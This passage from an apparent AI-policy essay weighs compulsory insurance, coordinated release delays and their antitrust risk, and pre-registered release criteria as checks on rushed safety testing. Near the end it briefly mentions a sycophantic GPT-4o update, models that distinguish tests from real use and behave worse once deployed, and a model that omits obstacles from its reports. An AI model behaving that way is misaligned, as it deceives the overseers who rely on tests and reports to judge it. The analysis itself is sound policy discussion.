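Compulsory insurance could make the developer pay for expected harm before any occurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and that four more weeks of work would halve that chance. An insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would lower its premium from $1 billion to $500 million. That $500 million saving exceeds the $440 million of margin lost by waiting, so the developer would wait. If the initial chance were 0.1 percent, waiting would save only $50 million, and the developer would release immediately.

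An insurer would also have its own reason to read the test results sceptically, which could counter both a favourable reading and a looser standard. But nobody has enough experience of AI catastrophes to price them well. Nolan reports Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover one. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor operators to have insurance but limits their total liability. A similar limit for AI would again leave the worst disasters out of the developer's calculation.

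Liability can also discourage honest records. If a tester's written doubt may become evidence in court, managers might prefer that nobody write it down.

### Agreeing to wait

Amodei's September proposal also called for developers to coordinate the pace of progress. If they all delayed together, each would lose much less than by waiting alone, because the revenue window would largely move with the releases. Coordination would therefore reduce the pressure to shorten tests. But developers could still agree on a weak standard or interpret their own results too favourably, and a company outside the agreement could take their customers.

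An agreement between competitors to hold back products may also be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society said low bids would lead to dangerous construction, but the Court held that only Congress could make an exception to competition on such grounds.

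Competition authorities would have reason to suspect a joint delay, since it can also keep prices up. New, cheaper model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $46 million a week. If Anthropic had agreed with its rivals to hold back those versions for four weeks, its customers might have paid up to $185 million more.

A law could remove most of the legal risk by setting a minimum testing period for every developer or by exempting agreements that a regulator had approved. A developer could also independently announce what evidence would make it delay a release. This would avoid an explicit agreement, though regulators might still object if developers used their announcements to arrange one.

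### Release criteria fixed in advance

Medical researchers often register how they will judge a drug trial before they see the results, so that they can't choose the most flattering measure afterwards. Before testing a model, a developer could likewise publish how long the tests will last, which results would block release and how much weight it will give experts' doubts.

This would address all three routes to an early release. A shorter test or a looser limit would be visible, and the developer would have to explain it. Reading the evidence favourably would be harder because the rule for reading it would already exist. In the earlier example of testers who felt that something was wrong, a developer that had committed to counting their doubts would have to wait, because the chance of a flaw would be 8.6 percent, above its limit of 5 percent.

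The rule would be expensive to keep. If 8.6 percent of the models it held back were flawed and each four-week delay cost $0.44 billion in margin, the developer would give up about $5 billion for every flawed model it stopped. After several false alarms, managers would be tempted to change the rule before the next model, and they could truthfully say that most of the models it delayed had been sound.

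Fixed criteria also can't cover a danger that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI had no required test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so a list of test scores fixed in advance would have let the update through. A rule that expert doubts must delay a launch might have delayed it. Models that can distinguish tests from real use may also meet the criteria but behave worse once released.

Embedded evaluators could make such a commitment harder to abandon. The developer would give them its criteria, including any confidential details, before testing, and the evaluators would publish whether the developer had followed those criteria. If OpenAI had done this for GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders would know whether the model's tendency to omit obstacles from its reports was within OpenAI's original limit, or whether OpenAI had moved the limit.
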